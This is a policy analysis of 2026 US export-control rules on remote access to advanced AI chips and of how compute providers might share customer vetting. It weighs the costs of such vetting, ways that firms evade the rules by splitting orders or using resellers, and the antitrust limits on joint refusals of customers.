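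In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how officials review license applications for certain chips. The conditions for sales to China, published in the Federal Register, require the buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from reaching the chips remotely. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The buyer in China therefore checks its own customers on behalf of the American government, but has little to gain from turning any of them away.

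The biggest change came on November 19, 2026, when an interim rule on remote access took effect. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. A headline on The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. The Treasury, which also oversees the American anti-money-laundering rules, wrote the new rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".)

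The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the sender knows the data center will give companies from China, Macau or other D:5 countries access to a "significant volume" of computing power. If the data center starts serving such companies after it has the chips, its owner or operator needs the license. A data center that was already serving them has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network.

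According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. The new rule therefore covers companies from the listed countries that are much too small to train a frontier model.

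The rule also adds a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are excluded if they meet reporting conditions. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that, in response, lenders in the region increasingly want to see a data center's export license before they release money for chips, and that some are delaying loans. The lenders are using information gathered for export control to protect themselves, which gives data centers that need loans a strong reason to get their paperwork right.

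The threshold may still change, because BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up computing power across sites. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that China had exploited such loopholes for years.

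### The bills on remote access

The November rule regulates the export and foreign transfer of chips, so it seems not to cover chips that never leave the United States. It probably wouldn't apply to a Chinese company renting chips in a Virginia data center. The Remote Access Security Act would fill that gap by letting BIS regulate remote use directly.

A first version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House passed a revised version on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* names two Republicans and two Democrats behind the Senate bill. Congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*, an unofficial record, lists the House bill's referral to the Senate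 Banking Committee as the last step.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that industry groups and foreign governments oppose the bill, and that the governments are wary of giving Washington such broad power over a service that crosses borders. By contrast, IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and recommends a wider definition. Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) advises companies to prepare for more customer verification and for records of individual transactions. Foreign data centers already need much of this to comply with the November rule.

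### One customer at one data center

Suppose a data center in Japan rents 800 H100 chips to a company in Singapore. The operator first confirms that the company exists, as a bank would, and then traces its owners. A Cayman Islands holding company owns 55 percent of the shares, and the holding company belongs to a group headquartered in Shenzhen. Because the customer's ultimate parent is Chinese and 800 chips are over the limit, the rental needs a license.

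A bank's file would help with this, but banks look for beneficial owners, while the export rule depends on where the parent company has its headquarters. Under the rule, data centers must also look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. If the Shenzhen group owned only 10 percent, a bank might not record the stake. The data center would still need to know about it, even though a stake that small would not normally make the group a parent.

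The threshold, as Morrison Foerster describes it, seems to apply to the total computing power that a data center provides to all companies from the listed countries. Twenty such customers with 40 chips each would exceed it, because together they would use 800. A data center can't be sure it is under the threshold until it knows who owns its small customers too, so being small doesn't necessarily exempt a customer from questions.

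Now suppose the Singapore company has no Chinese owners but is a reseller, and rents all 800 chips to a subsidiary of the Shenzhen group. Checks on the reseller itself find no problems, and it pays its bills on time. The rule covers indirect access, so the operator has to find out who the reseller's customers are. Correspondent banks have a similar problem with their respondents' customers, but unlike a respondent bank, a compute reseller may have no license, supervisor or legal duty to check anyone.

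Finally, the operator must know what the chips are being used for. If the Shenzhen group uses them to recommend videos, the exception for recommender systems may apply. But the group could use the same chips to train a language model the following week. The operator might notice the change in load, but a file compiled when the customer signed up wouldn't show it.

### How compute differs from banking

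| Point of comparison | Banks | Compute providers | Effect on pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Thousands | Three hold most of the general cloud market, with many smaller specialists | Easier to start, harder to complete |
| Firms used by one large customer | Often several | At least five for OpenAI, but unknown for mid-sized customers | Unclear |
| Value of one account | Often modest compared with the cost of checks | Up to billions of dollars a year | Harder, because savings matter less |
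| Facts beyond identity | Purpose of the account and expected payments | Parent's headquarters, amount of computing, end use and final user | Harder |
| Ways to hide | Shell companies and front owners | The same, plus resellers and borrowed logins | More reason to share warnings |
| Source of the rules | National laws based on a common international standard | Mainly American export law | Easier |
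| Reliance on another firm's check | Allowed under conditions | No equivalent in American export law | Harder |
| Supervisor | Yes | A licensing and enforcement agency | Harder |

Synergy Research Group estimated in mid-2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received about 63 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure. Three companies can agree on a questionnaire more easily than the twelve banks that wrote the baseline for SWIFT's registry. But that spending includes storage and ordinary web hosting, so the figure is weak evidence of who rents out AI chips. A restricted company would probably go to a smaller operator that asks fewer questions, so a scheme limited to these three could cover most customers and still miss most of the evasion.

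The largest AI developers use many providers. By November 2025 OpenAI had agreed to rent computing from Microsoft, Oracle, Google, CoreWeave and Amazon. Under the break-even formula for utilities, five members per customer would give a healthy saving, but providers already know who OpenAI is without a shared file. The customers that most need vetting are obscure companies, and they may well use one provider at a time, since moving large amounts of data is slow and expensive. If so, a shared file would save the least on these companies, which take the most work to check. No published figures seem to show how many providers they use.

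OpenAI's contract with Amazon was worth $38 billion over seven years, or more than $5 billion a year. Even the 800 chips in Japan would bring in about $14 million a year at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. Spending $20,000 to investigate that customer would take less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Providers with customers this large therefore have much less to gain than banks from avoiding repeated checks. A large account also gives a provider a reason not to look closely. An outside body would not depend on that customer's payments, although it might depend on the provider's subscription.

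The number of large customers is probably small too. A utility that saved $7,500 on each one, as in the earlier example of multinationals at several banks, would save $7.5 million a year on 1,000 customers. That might cover the costs of a small organisation, but not one with fixed costs of $22 million a year.

The better reason to pool customer information is that one provider can't see what a customer does at another. A restricted company could rent 600 chips from each of five unconnected data centers. If none of them had other customers from the listed countries, each would be under the limit, though the company would have 3,000 chips in total. The rule adds data centers together only when they are "linked", meaning networked to work as a unified whole. This evasion would not suit a very large training run, whose chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work for many smaller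 experiments or for running finished models. A customer expelled by one provider can also apply to another, as customers dropped by Danish banks can.

Providers would have to share more than registered facts to close these gaps. The number of chips a customer rents could reveal when it plans to release a model, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all compete with some of their own customers in AI. Invidem's banks avoided sharing data with any competitive value, but the data most useful for vetting compute customers are also the most sensitive. A shared record of each customer's ultimate parent would be much less contentious. Because every data center faces the same question about that parent under the November rule, a shared body would also avoid some of the national differences that caused problems for Invidem.

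Shell companies weaken any scheme based on a check at sign-up. A new company with a respectable director can pass and then let someone else use its login. Banks face the same problem, but they have decades of guidance and inspections to learn from. Compute providers have a technical advantage because they can see how customers use the machines and where they connect from, though a customer can route its connection through another country.

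American export law has no equivalent of the bank reliance rules, so a provider that accepts another's check gets no protection if the check was wrong. BIS grants licenses and punishes violations, but it doesn't routinely examine providers' customer files as a bank supervisor would. No international body sets common compute rules for other countries, as FATF does for banks, though Egan and Heim saw one as necessary for the long term.

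Export law also limits how far a provider can rely on a shared file. In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. If a shared file lists the Singapore company's parent as Japanese, but the company's engineers all log in from Shenzhen, the data center can't use the file as a reason to ignore the logins.

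## Designing shared vetting for compute customers

A data center operator has to act on suspicious logins regardless of what its customer file contains, but it would save work if someone else had already traced the customer's owners. As of December 2026, no group of compute providers seems to share the work of tracing owners. However, there is a detailed proposal for sharing warnings, and other industries have run joint checks for years.

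### Proposals and precedents

Kelly and Saade (2025), in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, came closest to designing a shared body. They examined a clause in BIS's January 2024 proposal under which membership of a "consortium" would have helped a provider seeking exemption from the customer identification program. Microsoft partly funded the study, and most of the working group came from cloud providers. The providers shared the earlier commenters' doubts about identity checks at sign-up and preferred to pool signs of abuse. One member said attackers now spread their work across several clouds, which makes them harder to detect.

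The consortium would be a nonprofit trade association, starting with American providers of every size and later adding reputable foreign ones and cybersecurity firms. Kelly and Saade advised against making government agencies standing members, partly because a court might then treat the consortium as an agent of the government, bound by constitutional limits on searches. Members would first compare methods, then exchange warning signs, and eventually train a joint detection model. Each provider would train a copy on its own records and send back only the changes to the model, so it would never have to share the records themselves.

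This plan was meant for hackers and probably suits AI clusters less well, because there are few large customers and even fewer confirmed evaders for a model to learn from. BSA, a software trade group, asked the Commerce Department to consider separating its rules on hackers from its rules on AI, because the two had different goals.

Nvidia already does something like joint screening through its control of chip supply. It told cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to an FT report described by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Later that month, Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cited a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia's chips were refusing to supply any neocloud (a company that buys AI chips mainly to rent them out) that rented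 capacity to Chinese firms. Neoclouds must also give Nvidia a list of their customers and each one's capacity needs before they get chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, citing The Information. Cloud providers must join a monitoring program to become official partners, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

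With those lists, Nvidia could notice a company renting 600 chips from each of five data centers, a pattern no single data center could detect. But Nvidia has not published its requirements, so a refused customer may not know which one it failed to meet.

Governments can also vet a business once on behalf of many suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let officials approve a foreign data center in advance, so that exporters could supply it without a separate license each time. That approval covers the operator, whereas a shared vetting body would vet the operator's customers.

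Synthetic DNA makers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have shared a screening protocol since 2009. Each company checks its own orders and customers and decides whether to sell. A suspicious buyer can still try a company outside the consortium, which may be cheaper because it spends nothing on screening. In 2023, several large online platforms joined Lantern, a program for exchanging signals about accounts involved in child sexual exploitation. A platform that receives a signal does its own investigation before acting on the account.

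In the American background check for gun sales, by contrast, a dealer sends the buyer's details to the FBI or a state agency, which answers "proceed", "denied" or "delayed" without giving reasons. A buyer who is denied can ask the government for the reason and challenge it. Because the law sets the criteria, dealers who turn away the same person have not agreed among themselves to do so.

### A company with owners in four places

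Suppose an Irish drug-design company wants 6,000 H100 chips, 2,000 from each of three providers with data centers in Japan. A holding company in Cyprus owns 60 percent of the drug-design company, and the founders own the rest. A partnership in the Cayman Islands owns all of the holding company. A manager in Abu Dhabi makes the partnership's decisions, but a group headquartered in Shenzhen supplied 45 percent of the partnership's money.

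The Shenzhen group therefore has an indirect stake of 27 percent (0.6 × 0.45). If it also controls the partnership, it may be the company's ultimate parent. Each provider would then need a license under the November rule, since 2,000 chips is well above the limit of about 760.

A shared body could give the three providers verified facts about a customer and let each decide whether to accept it, or it could give them a verdict. Neither service exists, so we can only infer how either service would treat this company from the bank utilities and export law.

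### A service that supplies facts

The company uploads its registration papers, the partnership agreement and its directors' passports once. The body's staff compare them with the registers in Ireland, Cyprus and the Cayman Islands. They note which links in the ownership chain a register confirms and which only the company has asserted. With the company's permission, each provider receives the chain, the sources and the dates of the checks, but not the names of the other providers. The body never learns how many chips the company wants, what it will pay or what it plans to run.

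Providers already have much of that other information from billing and running their machines. But they typically can't inspect a customer's code or data, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. Some sell "confidential" computing designed to make this impossible, which is one reason Egan and Heim thought a customer's stated plans would be hard to verify.

Each provider must therefore still find out who will use the chips and for what, and whether the company resells access. It must also add up the computing power it supplies to customers from the listed countries, and judge whether the Shenzhen group's stake and any special rights amount to control.

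Suppose a secret side letter lets the Shenzhen group replace the partnership's manager. The body misses it, and all three providers rent out their chips without a license. Each provider would answer to BIS for its own rental, and the outcome would depend largely on what it knew or had avoided finding out. A careful file from the body would help the provider's defense but not guarantee its success. The provider could also claim compensation from the body, up to any limit in their contract.

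The opposite mistake is easier to fix. If the body's staff confuse the Cypriot holding company with a sanctioned company of almost the same name, the Irish company can read its file and point out the error. The body should have to correct the file within a few days and notify everyone who received the old version. If a provider sees the correct file and still refuses the company, the company can complain to that provider or try another.

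A regulator could inspect the body's methods and see which providers had opened the file, but not how much computing the company used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits to measure this. Each provider would calculate total operations by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips. At 40 percent of peak speed, the 2,000 H100s at one provider perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, and all 6,000 perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵. If a regulator set a limit of 10²⁵ operations, it would need to combine audits from at least two providers to see that the company had exceeded it. Because the audits are fairly invasive, the paper suggests confining them to heavy users in high-risk countries.

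When rules change, facts also remain more useful than verdicts. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, with the suspension due to end on November 9, 2026, unless BIS extended it. A provider with the full ownership percentages can apply whichever rule is in force, while a body that had stored only "pass" would have to reopen the file.

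### A service that supplies a verdict

The company sends the body the same documents, along with a description of its planned use and a list of any customers it has. Each provider then asks whether it may rent 2,000 chips to the company for a year, and the body answers only "pass", "fail" or "refer".

Providers learn less from this body than they would from a service that shares facts, but the body itself learns much more. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) warned that hackers might target cloud providers to steal scanned identity documents. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* added that stores of customer data would attract government orders. Both objected to records that each provider would hold separately. A single body holding the ownership papers and chip orders of hundreds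 of AI developers would be a more attractive target. It could limit the damage from a theft by deleting passport scans once it had verified them, much as the FBI must quickly destroy the identifying details of approved gun buyers.

The provider must still make sure that the people logging in belong to the company that passed, and that the company stays within the approved request. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that a cloud provider can keep verifying its users and cut off access, while an exporter has little control over a chip after selling it. A pass could therefore need renewing every few months, and end immediately if the company changed hands.

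For this company, a careful body would probably answer "refer", because the documents don't establish who controls the partnership. That answer would help the providers very little, since they would have to investigate without the documents. The body would do better to send the file to BIS, which can decide whether the rental needs a license. Without such an arrangement, the body would resolve only the easy cases, and the providers would still have to handle the rest.

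If the body missed the side letter and answered "pass", the law would protect the three providers as long as they had followed the verdict and seen nothing to contradict it. The body would be held responsible for the mistake instead, so it would need to be licensed and subject to penalties itself. Providers have already sought some protection. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked for clear safe harbors for providers whose identification programs adjust to risk, and for permission to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. Relying on certifications would reduce the work, but a customer willing to hide a side letter would probably also sign a false certificate.

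A company wrongly given a "fail" would lose all three suppliers at once. It would need the reasons, as far as secrecy allowed, and a review by someone who had not made the original decision. The review should have a short deadline, perhaps ten working days, because a company that loses its place in the queue for chips may wait months for another. After the review, the company should be able to go to court.

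A regulator with access to the body's records could see the documents, the verdicts and the total number of chips in one place. It could spot an order split among several providers, or the body could warn it of one, but there might be nothing to enforce unless the November rule changed, because the rule adds data centers together only if they are linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites assess whether to keep computing for customers from the listed countries separate, so the limit may become easier to avoid legally.

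### What shared vetting would save

The break-even formula for bank utilities also works here. All the figures in this estimate are assumptions, since no provider seems to have published what it spends on vetting a large customer:

- 500 customers rent large clusters from member providers, and each uses an average of 1.5 members (k).
- A provider working alone spends $20,000 a year on a customer's file (c).
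- The body replaces 60 percent of that work (s = 0.6).
- Each provider spends $2,000 on rechecking (v), and the body spends $9,000 on the file (u).

The yearly saving per customer is 1.5 × ($20,000 × 0.6 − $2,000) − $9,000, or $6,000. For 500 customers, that comes to $3 million before fixed costs, which would pay for 15 employees at $200,000 each and leave nothing for software, security or lawyers.

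| Providers per customer | Body's cost per file | Saving per customer | Saving for 500 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $9,000 | $6,000 | $3 million |
| 1 | $9,000 | $1,000 | $0.5 million |
| 1.5 | $12,000 | $3,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1 | $12,000 | −$2,000 | −$1 million |

If every customer uses only one provider, the saving falls to $1,000 each. That saving comes from assuming the body can do for $9,000 what costs a provider $12,000, not from sharing, and an ordinary contractor might match that price. If the body's work costs as much as the provider's, it loses $2,000 a year on each customer.

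Referrals also reduce the saving. If the body returns a fifth of the 500 files to the providers, and the providers start over, the $900,000 it spent on those files is wasted. The other 400 files save $2.4 million, so the total saving falls from $3 million to $1.5 million.

With fixed costs of, say, $8 million a year, the body would fall $5 million short at 1.5 providers per customer and $7.5 million short at one. On these figures, savings alone can't justify the body, so the case for it would have to rest on security or on keeping customers' information confidential.

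The security case for a shared body depends on how many evaders it would catch that separate checks miss. If it caught one every two years, the $5 million annual shortfall would be worth paying as long as each evasion did more than $10 million of harm. That much harm seems plausible for an illegal cluster of thousands of chips, but nobody knows how many evaders the body would catch. If it only verified ownership, it might catch very few, because providers still couldn't see one another's orders.

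Confidentiality could matter to customers that compete with their suppliers. An AI developer might rather show its partnership agreement to a neutral body than to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. That body would protect confidentiality best if it gave suppliers only a verdict, or at most the ownership chain without the underlying papers.

Providers could easily afford to cover the shortfall. If 500 customers each spent $14 million a year, roughly the cost of 800 chips in the earlier example, the $5 million shortfall would be 0.07 percent of their combined spending. But a provider that stayed out would avoid the levy and the awkward questions, so a voluntary levy would probably leave out the providers that most need watching. Customers could pay instead, but a body that depended on their fees would have a reason to approve them. Since the main benefit is national security, the government has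 the strongest reason to pay. It could give a fixed grant to an independent body, which might ease Kelly and Saade's concern about official control.

A legal duty to screen customers would bring in providers that would otherwise stay out of a shared vetting service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to renew his call for such a duty on December 8, 2026, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Providers would have to screen cloud customers that develop AI and report questionable behavior. Large companies like Microsoft can spread the cost of compliance over many customers, so smaller providers would gain more from a shared service.

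### When a joint refusal becomes a boycott

Three providers that read the same file on the Irish company and each refuse it may have acted independently, but if they agreed beforehand to refuse it, they have organized a boycott. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many joint refusals by weighing the benefits against the harm. But the Supreme Court explained in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) that courts may condemn a boycott outright, typically when firms with market power cut off a rival from something it needs to compete. Large cloud companies that jointly refused chips to an AI developer could fit that description, because some of them also sell AI models.

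*Cement Manufacturers* (1925) is a helpful precedent for a service that supplies facts. Builders had been ordering cement for the same job from several makers at once, and taking more than the job needed if the price rose. The makers pooled information about the contracts so that each could refuse deliveries it did not owe. The Supreme Court allowed this as protection against fraud. It also let the makers circulate the names of customers with overdue debts, because it found no agreement on how to treat those customers. Splitting a chip order to hide its size is a similar trick, although the cement makers were protecting their own money rather than national security.

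The members could still get into legal trouble through how they use the facts. If compliance staff from all three providers discussed the Irish company on a call and the providers refused it the next day, a court might infer that they had agreed to do so. Members should therefore never discuss named customers with one another, and the body should not tell one provider what another decided.

A verdict that members must follow is much riskier unless the law requires the refusal, and a good cause does not guarantee legal protection. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), dress designers boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that even if copying had been illegal, the designers could not combine to punish it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange made its members cut their private wires to an outside dealer without telling him why. The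 exchange had a legal duty to regulate its members, but the Court ruled against it because it had given the dealer no notice or hearing. The Court later held in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* that the lack of a hearing does not by itself make a refusal illegal, but a fair appeal would still make a verdict service easier to defend.

If export law already forbids a rental without a license, providers that refuse it are obeying the law. The antitrust risk grows if they together adopt a stricter private standard, such as refusing every company with a 10 percent Chinese shareholder. Nvidia has more freedom to set such terms for its own sales, because American law generally lets a single company choose its customers. It would lose much of that protection if neoclouds used Nvidia to coordinate their refusals, and its market power means it has to be more careful in any case.

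Existing antitrust exemptions fit shared vetting poorly. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law, but it expressly does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. An ownership chart is also not normally evidence of a cyber threat. The act is an unstable foundation as well, because its protections run only until December 11, 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that date and said industry groups wanted the protections extended through 2035. A House spending bill would extend them for a few months, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

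Providers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A refused customer could still sue for three times its losses. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers more protection, because it lets the government sponsor agreements among competitors for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims over what they do under the agreement. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies for the pandemic. It might also cover chip vetting, but nobody seems to have tried using it for that.

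Congress could write a narrower exemption. It could protect sharing listed ownership facts and refusing customers on export-law grounds, but not sharing information about prices, capacity or business plans. It could also require fair access for small providers and an independent appeal, and it could expire on a set date so that Congress would have to review the results. Even with an exemption, people who work for the providers should not decide individual cases.

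European law would matter too, at least for an Irish customer. Article 101 of the EU treaty restricts agreements between competitors, but in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006) the Court of Justice accepted a shared credit register on three conditions: the market must not be highly concentrated, the register must not reveal who the lenders are, and all lenders must have access on equal terms. A shared ownership file could meet the last two. The first is harder to meet because three companies have most of the general cloud market, so the members might have to show that the file's benefits justified the restriction on competition.

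The safest plan is probably for providers to start by sharing facts about customers, which they can do without a new statute if they are careful. They could share verdicts later, but only on questions that export law already answers, and with the Bureau of Industry and Security or a licensed body responsible for those verdicts.

### Before launch

These conditions are inferences from the bank utilities, export law and the competition cases.

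| Condition to settle | Sign that it has not been met |
|---|---|
| Members agree on the ownership facts they need | Providers still send customers their own ownership questionnaires |
| The founders know how many members a typical customer uses | Nobody has counted the overlap in a sample of real customers |
| Enough smaller providers have joined | A refused customer can quickly rent the same number of chips elsewhere |
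| BIS has explained how far providers may rely on the file | Members' lawyers insist on repeating the whole check |
| Someone can pay for a wrong pass | One bad file could produce claims larger than the body's capital and insurance |
| Each referral goes to someone who can decide | Hard cases return to the providers without the documents |
| Competition lawyers have approved the structure | Members discuss named customers, or must follow verdicts that no law requires |
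| Customers can correct mistakes | A test company cannot get a planted error removed by the deadline |
| The body protects and deletes sensitive data | Outside testers can reach the files, or old passports are still in them |
| Funding covers several years at the current size | The budget balances only if membership grows |
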